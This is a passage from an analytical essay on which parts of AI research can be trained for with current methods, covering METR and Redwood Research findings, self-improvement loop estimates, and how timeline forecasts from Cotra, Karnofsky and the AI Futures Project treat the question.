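Interpretations of experimental results are harder to check. A new model may do better than an old one because the idea being tested works, because the old model had poor settings, or because some test questions were in the training data. A follow-up experiment can sometimes distinguish these explanations, but someone has to think of them first. Developers could create practice tasks by planting a known fault in a training run and asking a model to find it. These tasks have definite answers, but planted faults may be more obvious than the ones that mislead researchers.

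Practice also becomes expensive when it includes experiments. If each of the 640,000 attempts in a training run included a $10 experiment, the experiments would cost $6.4 million. At $1,000 each they would cost $640 million, and at $1 million each, $640 billion. Developers can therefore give a model a lot of practice at small experiments but almost none at large ones.

| Kind of work | Data | Speed of feedback | Ease of checking |
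|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a specification | Plentiful, and developers can generate more exercises | Seconds to hours | Easy with thorough tests, though they may miss poor design |
| Making code faster | Good for ordinary programs; scarce and mostly private for large-scale training | Seconds to minutes on one machine; much longer on thousands | Easy if the output should stay the same; harder if the change affects what a model learns |
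| Small experiments | A model can produce its own by running them | Minutes to days | Fairly easy if a cheap benchmark gives the answer, but noise requires repetition |
| Large training runs | Few examples, mostly private | Weeks to months | Possible, but each check can cost millions of dollars |
| Choosing questions | Papers show what researchers chose, rarely what they rejected | Months to years | Hard, because a good question can fail through poor execution or bad luck |
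| Interpreting results | Papers give the final explanation, rarely the mistaken ones before it | Hours if a small follow-up can settle it; sometimes years | Easy for planted faults; hard for new phenomena |

### Why cheap checking helps twice

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, changed his view of this candidate in early 2026 because models had become much better than he expected at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had predicted that their 50% time horizon would be about 4 times as long on these tasks as on METR's tests, not 20 times, and he now thought well over 100 times was plausible.

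As of 1 March 2026, he tentatively put the horizon on these tasks between a month and several years, if the model's computing budget was about what a person would cost. The horizon for 90% success was much shorter. He based his estimate partly on his own trials, and also on a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself and results that other groups had shown him.

Greenblatt argues that models benefit at two stages when work is easy to check. During training, developers can score huge numbers of attempts. When the model later does a real task, it can write its own tests and keep improving its work based on what fails. A model that is 99% reliable on each step has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step job. If its tests catch 95% of its mistakes and it corrects them, that chance rises to about 95%.

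Greenblatt thinks the second stage matters more. A task may be easy for a developer to score in training but hard for the model to check while working, for example because only the developer has an answer key. He thinks such tasks are much closer to those that are hard for anyone to check than to those the model can check for itself. If he is right, building better graders for AI research would help less than progress in programming suggests. For example, a model whose interpretations of old experiments were graded against known answers would still have no answer key when interpreting a new one.

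Self-checking also works only if the model can improve its work bit by bit. Much software consists of many separate pieces to build and fix. Other software, such as a system that runs on many machines, needs a good overall design, which small repairs may never produce. The same is true of research that depends on a new idea.

By Greenblatt's account, most AI research at companies is not of the cheaply checked kind. It usually requires expensive experiments or good judgment. He lists several parts that do fit:

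- writing efficient code for an experiment or architecture that somebody has specified precisely;
- building straightforward tools for researchers;
- testing prompts and harnesses on a good, cheap benchmark;
- making some applications of AI run more efficiently.

He is unsure about building training environments and collecting data. A model can produce an environment quickly, but it is hard to tell whether the environment is good, and he doesn't know how much harm it would do if a large share were flawed. Speeding up a full-scale training run mostly doesn't fit either. Checking a speedup takes expensive experiments, and some changes that save time, such as having processors wait less for one another, may affect what the model learns.

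A model that is excellent at easily checked programming would speed up AI research only moderately before something else limited progress. In Redwood Research's earlier analysis of Anthropic's forecasts, Greenblatt guessed that models' time horizon on engineering tasks inside AI companies was about half as long as on METR's tests. He later put the difference at a factor of two or three. Combined with his factor of 20 between easily checked tasks and METR's tests, this makes the horizon on easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times as long as on a company's ordinary engineering tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests would have a horizon of 4 to 6 hours on the company's own work and 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked tasks.

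### What Greenblatt found in his own trials

Greenblatt also tried to automate several large projects with a harness he had written, and he relies heavily on the results in his judgments about research. Redwood Research has published his impressions but not the exact tasks, so others cannot repeat the tests.

Two of the tasks were software projects that Greenblatt thought would take people 3 to 30 years. On each, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but the result had bugs and missing features. The code was poor, and the models often stopped too early or worked on the wrong thing. These poor choices were not disastrous, because the models could keep testing and revising. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he thought 15 minutes of human advice every day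 or so would have helped a lot.

He also gave the models an AI research task that was easy to check, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The models made about as much progress as a strong professional could make in a few days to just over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue, and dividing their time between them. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and wasted much of it waiting for experiments to finish. Both kinds of task were easy to check, and the research task went worse mainly because it needed ideas.

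On small AI safety projects, his system could do relatively straightforward tasks that might take a person between a day and a few weeks. Its worst problem was judgment, since it made somewhat bad choices or rated results as good when they weren't. He often compensated by having it do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which added a lot of low-value work. That is affordable when each extra check costs a few cents, but a laboratory can't be so thorough with experiments that need thousands of processors.

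Greenblatt thinks this judgment, which researchers often call taste, is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. He thinks this is because taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from RL in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. He estimates that pretraining progresses at a half to a third of the speed of AI overall, though he thought its progress might be especially fast in 2026. He bases these estimates on experience and offers no test of taste that would confirm them.

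### Agents and people on the same budget

METR (2026) measured part of this difference more formally, using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. METR gives an AI agent a budget for computation and experiments and compares its progress with what people achieve for the same money, rather than asking how long a task takes a person. Agents usually do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

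METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Entrants had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds. METR used interviews with two frequent contributors to estimate that another 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It rounded this to $2,500 and called the estimate highly uncertain.

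METR then ran six long attempts with agents, which cost more than $10,000. The final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the original, and their apparent progress along the way was random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR judged that the contest's organiser would accept only about 70% of their changes. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, or roughly one second of training time.

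That sum also buys 20 hours of a person's work, so METR's result is not far from Greenblatt's estimate of a few days to just over a week. METR suggests that agents may fall behind because they can find only certain kinds of improvement. Such an agent will quickly find the ones within its reach, and spending more will not help it find the rest. Running it again mostly turns up the same improvements.

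In this contest, agents seem to have lacked ideas more than computing power. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which seems to support the objection about computing power. But METR had given the agents constant access to four clusters of powerful processors, which they probably used wastefully. METR expected a better harness to reduce the cost substantially without producing much larger improvements.

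The speedrun should suit agents better than most AI research does, because its goal is a single number, each trial takes less than two minutes, and progress comes in small steps. Some methods invented for it, including an optimisation algorithm called Muon, have been widely adopted elsewhere. METR tested agents working alone, though, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either would alone. The models' developers may also have trained them on this contest, in which case the results would overstate the agents' research ability.

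Other tests show a similar division. Cunningham and colleagues summarise reports that AI companies published with recent models. The models generally outperformed people given 8 to 40 hours for optimisation problems, but they solved few complex debugging problems. A model can learn from every trial when making a program faster, but when debugging it may get no useful signal until it has guessed the cause.

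### Reported gains in productivity

Companies and surveys report much larger effects on people who use AI in their work. Redwood Research recounts that in 2025, Anthropic employees said Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they added to the company's programs. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain from the later Claude Mythos Preview. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reported that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

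The gains in speed are all people's own estimates, and people may not judge their own speed well. METR notes that some evidence suggests people can do worse with AI help than without it. Lines of code are easier to count but don't measure research, since a model may write long programs for a simple job, or code for experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running. Still, the reported gains have grown with each generation of models, which probably reflects more than enthusiasm.

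Anthropic also asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on its harness. Four thought it could, but most did not. The survey was small, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A faster researcher can build a better model, which makes the researcher faster still. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to AI companies' use of their own tools. Some observers see it as the beginning of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop's strength by asking whether progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed.

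Their calculation follows one turn of the loop:

1. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient. In recent years, effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, so they estimate that efficiency grows in proportion to effort.
2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results in one score. A tripling of efficiency raises it by about 6.5 × ln 3, or 7 points.
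3. More capable models add to research effort. To keep the loop going at full strength, those 7 points have to triple research effort again.

As a formula, progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

If the return to research is 1, each point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points nearly double research effort, but it would have to triple. The researchers conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising and could pass the threshold soon.

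This conclusion could easily change with better data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a tenfold estimate. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the present 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, in which case each unit of effort has produced less and the threshold is higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

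The 9% may also be too high, since it comes from self-reported gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate it: multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number reflects how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI workers to reach 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. However, the data behind the 0.15 to 0.3 range is old.

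Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee faster progress, since improvements could keep getting harder to find. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on, and the others would then limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements take few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new architectures. AI could therefore cause only a brief burst of progress.

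They also distinguish the abilities that improve AI research from those that raise economic output. A loop could make models increasingly good at optimising algorithms while data shortages held them back in medicine or management. This would weaken the argument for Cotra's lower bar.

The speed of AI progress can't settle whether AI advances are producing further advances in a self-amplifying loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be fast without such a loop, for instance because research was already very productive. The loop can also start before any acceleration is visible, because the first few gains are small. Finding out would require companies to publish what they spend on people, experiments and AI workers, and how many of their technical advances came from AI.

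### Which parts developers can train for now

Developers can train models to write code to a precise specification and to make it faster, as long as the tests run on a few machines. The remaining problem is the quality of the tests. Developers can also train models to run small experiments and improve a score on a benchmark that takes little compute, though METR's results suggest that models soon run out of useful changes to try. Models can write and test many of the components of a large training run, but developers can't afford to let them practise on the whole run.

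Debugging and interpretation look partly trainable, because developers can reward a model for finding any fault that they planted or that a small follow-up experiment can confirm. It isn't clear how well practice on such faults would prepare a model for a result that nobody understands, and the low scores on complex debugging suggest that models still need to improve a lot.

Choosing research questions looks like the hardest part of AI research to train for. Experts could rate ideas before anyone tests them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025) in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. But an idea that impresses a reviewer may not work. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI systems did research. Developers could instead ask a model to predict which past ideas succeeded, but its pretraining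 data may include the outcomes.

Good judgment about small experiments might carry over to large ones. Greenblatt thinks this transfer may not be very hard, and that developers can afford some practice with experiments that cost many times more than running the model. He still expects that, at the current rate, models will take at least several years to match the best human researchers at getting results from scarce resources.

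AI systems might not need to be very capable to speed up AI research a lot. As Greenblatt understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unexciting work that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas, so AI systems that worked like very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would help a great deal. With moderately better judgment, they could do months of this work on their own, though people would still have to supply the ideas and some of the taste, and decide which experiments got processor time.

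## How timeline forecasts handle the question

Developers can train models for some parts of AI research, but nobody knows how much the other parts will slow progress. Anyone who forecasts a date for transformative AI assumes an answer, even without stating it. Two forecasters who agree about budgets, processors and algorithms can still give dates more than a decade apart because they assume different answers.

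### Two forecasts in one

One way to make the position explicit is to give two forecasts and a weight. Say a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 80% if current methods can train for a suitable task, and at 10% if they can't. The 10% allows for somebody inventing a better method in time. If the forecaster is 70% confident that such a task is trainable, the overall chance is

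0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%

A second forecaster who accepts both figures but is only 30% confident gets

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

The table extends the example to other years. All the numbers are invented.

| By | If trainable | If not | Forecaster 70% confident | Forecaster 30% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 45% | 3% | 32% | 16% |
| 2035 | 80% | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| 2040 | 90% | 18% | 68% | 40% |
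| 2050 | 95% | 35% | 77% | 53% |
| 2060 | 97% | 50% | 83% | 64% |

The first forecaster reaches 50% in about 2033 and the second in about 2048, although they disagree about nothing except trainability.

Each year without transformative AI is also evidence about whether the task is trainable. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, the first forecaster's confidence that the task is trainable should fall from 70% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or about 34%, because that outcome had a 20% chance if the task was trainable and a 90% chance if it wasn't. A forecast of this kind therefore has a lot of probability in the next decade or so, followed by a long tail, which a single median date doesn't show.

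### Why the conditions should not simply be multiplied

Trainability can be split into architecture, data and reward, with a probability estimated for each. Multiplying the estimates is right only if the three are independent, and they probably aren't. A model that learns from few examples needs less data and fewer scores, and one that can check its own work supplies some of its own reward. At 60% each, the chance of meeting all three requirements is about 22% if they are independent, but 60% if one underlying fact decides them all.

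Forecasters should estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones hold. Someone might give 60% to the architecture, 80% to the data given a good architecture, and 90% to the reward given both, which comes to 43%. A single task is more likely to meet every condition if the conditions share a cause, but a long list of candidate tasks adds less to the chance that one will work if they all face the same obstacle.

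Developers also move money to whatever is scarce. With three independent conditions at 60% each, there is a 43% chance that exactly one is missing. If developers could meet that condition half the time by concentrating on it, the chance of having all three would rise from 22% to 43%. This adjustment counts the extra effort twice if the 60% estimates already include it. Extra effort also helps with some shortages more than others, since a larger budget buys more practice environments but does not make a patient's disease progress faster.

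### Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

Cotra's 2020 report gives no separate probability that such a task can be trained for. She expressed most of her uncertainty about this as uncertainty about how much computation training would take, by spreading 65% of her probability over short, medium and long effective horizons. She gave 5% to training taking roughly as much computation as a human brain does before adulthood, 10% to it taking as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, and 10% to a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all these estimates were too low.

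Cotra estimated about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was about 2052, which she rounded to 2050. This approach can represent slow feedback, which increases the computation needed for training, but it has no obvious way to represent missing data, because more computation can't replace records that nobody made. Cotra dealt with such problems informally. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when an unforeseen bottleneck could cause delays, and understated it in the long term, when researchers would probably have found other methods.

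In 2022 she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The first two reasons she listed were the lower threshold and her new view that training on short tasks might be enough. Both concern how the task is defined or whether it can be trained for. But she had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the rates she assumed for prices, algorithms and spending, that correction alone makes a given training run affordable two or three years sooner.

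Commenters found it odd that the new numbers had the probability of transformative AI rising by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing fast from a low base and could not keep doing so for long. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to spend more. The two-part forecast gives another reason for such a drop in the yearly increase, because if very large budgets have not produced transformative AI by 2040, current methods are less likely to be able to produce it at all. One commenter still thought the drop was too sharp, because nobody could be sure that growth in spending would slow right around 2040.

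### Which of the 2020 inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's first forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she did not account for longer training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 in the roughly threefold difference in annual growth. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

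Crox also put the new data into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that horizon length mattered little, because the extreme assumptions in Cotra's average roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change her result. This is true of the average, but much less so for a forecaster who is confident in one horizon class. Cotra's median estimates of training compute for the short and long classes differ by a factor of ten million. Effective compute takes almost seven years to grow that much at 10.7-fold a year, and nearly 13 years at 3.6-fold. Disagreements about the horizon therefore make less difference to the forecast date while faster growth lasts.

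Alexander also thinks METR's results rule out the short class, because models now do tasks that take people hours and are still not generally intelligent. But he is confusing METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon, which is a different quantity. Testing her short class would require training a brain-sized model on quick feedback, with a median estimate of 10³¹ FLOP, and nobody has come close to that. So the review identifies a large error in her estimate of algorithmic progress but doesn't show whether she was right about the horizon.

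A forecaster who doubts current methods still has to estimate how long a replacement would take, and one criticism that Alexander discusses applies to this other half of the two-part forecast. Yudkowsky argued in reply to Cotra that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a new approach before then. No new approach of the kind he had in mind has appeared, but Alexander points out that Yudkowsky needed either a new approach or faster progress from deep learning, and that deep learning has paid off faster than Cotra expected.

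### Setting bounds

Karnofsky didn't think Cotra's method could identify the most likely year for transformative AI, since it leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Instead, he used her report to decide which probabilities he could take seriously.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found reasonable |
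|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to work on everything else. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if that were not enough. Mild surprise would normally mean a probability of 60% to 65% for him, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He thought transformative AI by 2036 would require several uncertain things to go right, including assembling suitable data and environments.

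These ranges depend on his expectation that effort will move to data once computing power is plentiful. Events have partly supported this expectation, since developers began spending heavily on practice environments while computing power was still scarce, sooner than his argument requires. But the argument is about what people will try to do, and it is strongest for problems that more work can solve. If a task's results take ten years to appear, even 40 years allows only four rounds of feedback.

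### Forecasting a problem that shows no progress

Kokotajlo challenged greghb, who doubted that suitable data existed, to turn that doubt into a forecast. He asked whether, if there had been little progress on the data problem in the past ten years, greghb expected none in the next ten, and therefore perhaps 50 years until transformative AI. greghb admitted to not having worked this out, and asked how anyone forecasts when "a line of zero slope eventually turns up". greghb thought that if the field lacked a basic idea, the only option might be general methods for predicting breakthroughs, the kind of vague modelling Cotra had tried to avoid.

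One such method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in *n* years of trying, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that it happens in the next *m* years. After ten years without success, the chance for the next ten is 10/21, or 48%. If the count starts 65 years ago, around the beginning of AI research, the chance is 10/76, or 13%. The result depends mostly on the start date chosen, and serious effort on data and environments is recent.

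Scores can also stay flat because a test is too hard to register early progress. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year. Someone extrapolating from the earliest scores would have predicted almost none of that rise. But developers had a score to improve on ARC-AGI-3, whereas skills such as choosing research questions still have no agreed test.

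### Extrapolating from what models can do

The AI Futures Project avoids estimates of the brain. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's time horizons and extends them in four steps:

1. Continue the trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete.
2. Guess how long a task a model must be able to do before it amounts to an "automated coder", which could replace a leading company's whole coding staff.
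3. Adjust the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for the possibility that each doubling comes more easily than the last.
4. Estimate how fast models then improve at research taste, until they match the best human researcher.

Trainability affects mainly the second and fourth steps. The required horizon must account for the gap between METR's tidy tests and a company's real work, and Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, did not know whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, the two would be reached a little over three years apart. At seven months per doubling, the gap would be six years.

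The model also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. His colleague Eli Lifland thought this might be too optimistic where developers can't rely on synthetic data. His version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unforeseen mistakes in the model. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by about mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. That range extends about five years before his median and more than fifty years after it, as the two-part forecast would lead one to expect.

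Kokotajlo's median was around 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman researcher. He considered two limits of current methods especially plausible, in continual learning and data efficiency, but was not sure AI research requires either. Training in far more varied environments, with much longer tasks, might be enough. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

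By August the forecasters were relying less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They track the uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 times as fast to 3 times as fast counts as two doublings, from 0.5 to 2. Uplift measures real work directly, including the parts that models do badly, but the figures come largely from engineers' impressions of their own speed.

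They also extrapolated revenue for the December 2025 model. They estimated that the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's present output, around the end of 2031. The calculation assumes that developers will keep finding valuable tasks to train for, so it can't help answer whether they will.

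### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

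Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had progressed about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, so large an effect by then had less than a 4% chance. In August he had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November all the update's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They count one as having arrived, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

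Their methods gave different dates. Extrapolating self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the recent rise in research taste gave the summer or early autumn of 2027. In the model runs where AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the median was February 2027. Requiring the factor to have been only 1.2 in May made the median later.

The February date depends heavily on the parts of research that are hard to train for. In the typical run that matched METR's estimate, models already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The forecasters inferred this from the speed of progress rather than measuring it. METR's staff had heard at Anthropic that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions. Many fast assistants with mediocre taste might produce the same speed, in which case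 the speed would be weaker evidence of how soon they could replace the researchers.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the index, which relies on easily checked tasks, might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign that data, computing power or algorithms would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said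 it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

The writer Ramez Naam draws almost the opposite lesson in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using published data on internal work at OpenAI and Google. He calculates that their models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the recent acceleration.

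A constant gap of this size would delay a forecast by only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If so, a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay. Part of the slow growth could come from employees giving better models harder work, which would hide some real improvement. And a model that often fails on 16-minute tasks can still save its users a lot of time if they notice the failures quickly. So the data from OpenAI and Google is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, but it makes replacing the researchers within a year look much harder.

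### Current positions and what separates them

In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, mostly because of models' success on easily checked software tasks. Full automation here means that removing all the people would slow progress by only about 5%, according to Redwood Research. He puts the probability of a slightly easier milestone, "parity", at 30%. At parity, losing its human researchers would hurt a company less than going back to the AI of 2020.

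These numbers date from March, eight months before METR's report. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR then estimated.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later.

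| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best people without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
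| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | No aggressive policy response |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 | No aggressive policy response |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | Not stated by Redwood Research |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |

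Much of the spread in forecasts comes from how they define the milestone. The experts' milestone covers law, teaching and management, while the first milestone in the table covers a single field. Wording can also matter a great deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year difference can hardly come from beliefs about what developers can train.

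Forecasters also disagree about computing power. Greenblatt expects its growth to begin slowing within about three years as chip production or investment reaches its limits, and a forecaster who expects no slowdown will give earlier dates for the same task. Adoption and regulation can also change the date. Cotra's original definition required a change in the world economy, which people can delay by refusing to use a system that works, whereas an automated coder needs only one company to adopt it. A commenter on her 2022 forecast pointed out that governments tightly regulate nuclear power and human cloning, and that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that ignored it would look badly wrong.

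A single probability can't show which of these issues a forecaster has in mind. In the opening example, someone only 30% confident in trainability arrived at a 31% chance by 2035. Someone else could be 70% confident but expect expensive computing or slow adoption, and so give only a 40% chance if the task is trainable. With the same 10% chance if it isn't, that forecast is also 31% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%). If a developer then showed convincingly that it could train for the task, the first forecaster should move to 80% and the second to only 40%.

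Greenblatt's forecast and the November update are easier to compare, because their milestones are similar and neither allows for a strong policy response. Some of the difference must come from evidence published between the two. The rest probably comes from different views about research taste. Greenblatt thought it was improving substantially more slowly than models' other skills, while Lifland and colleagues expect it to keep improving fast enough to match the best researchers within about a year.
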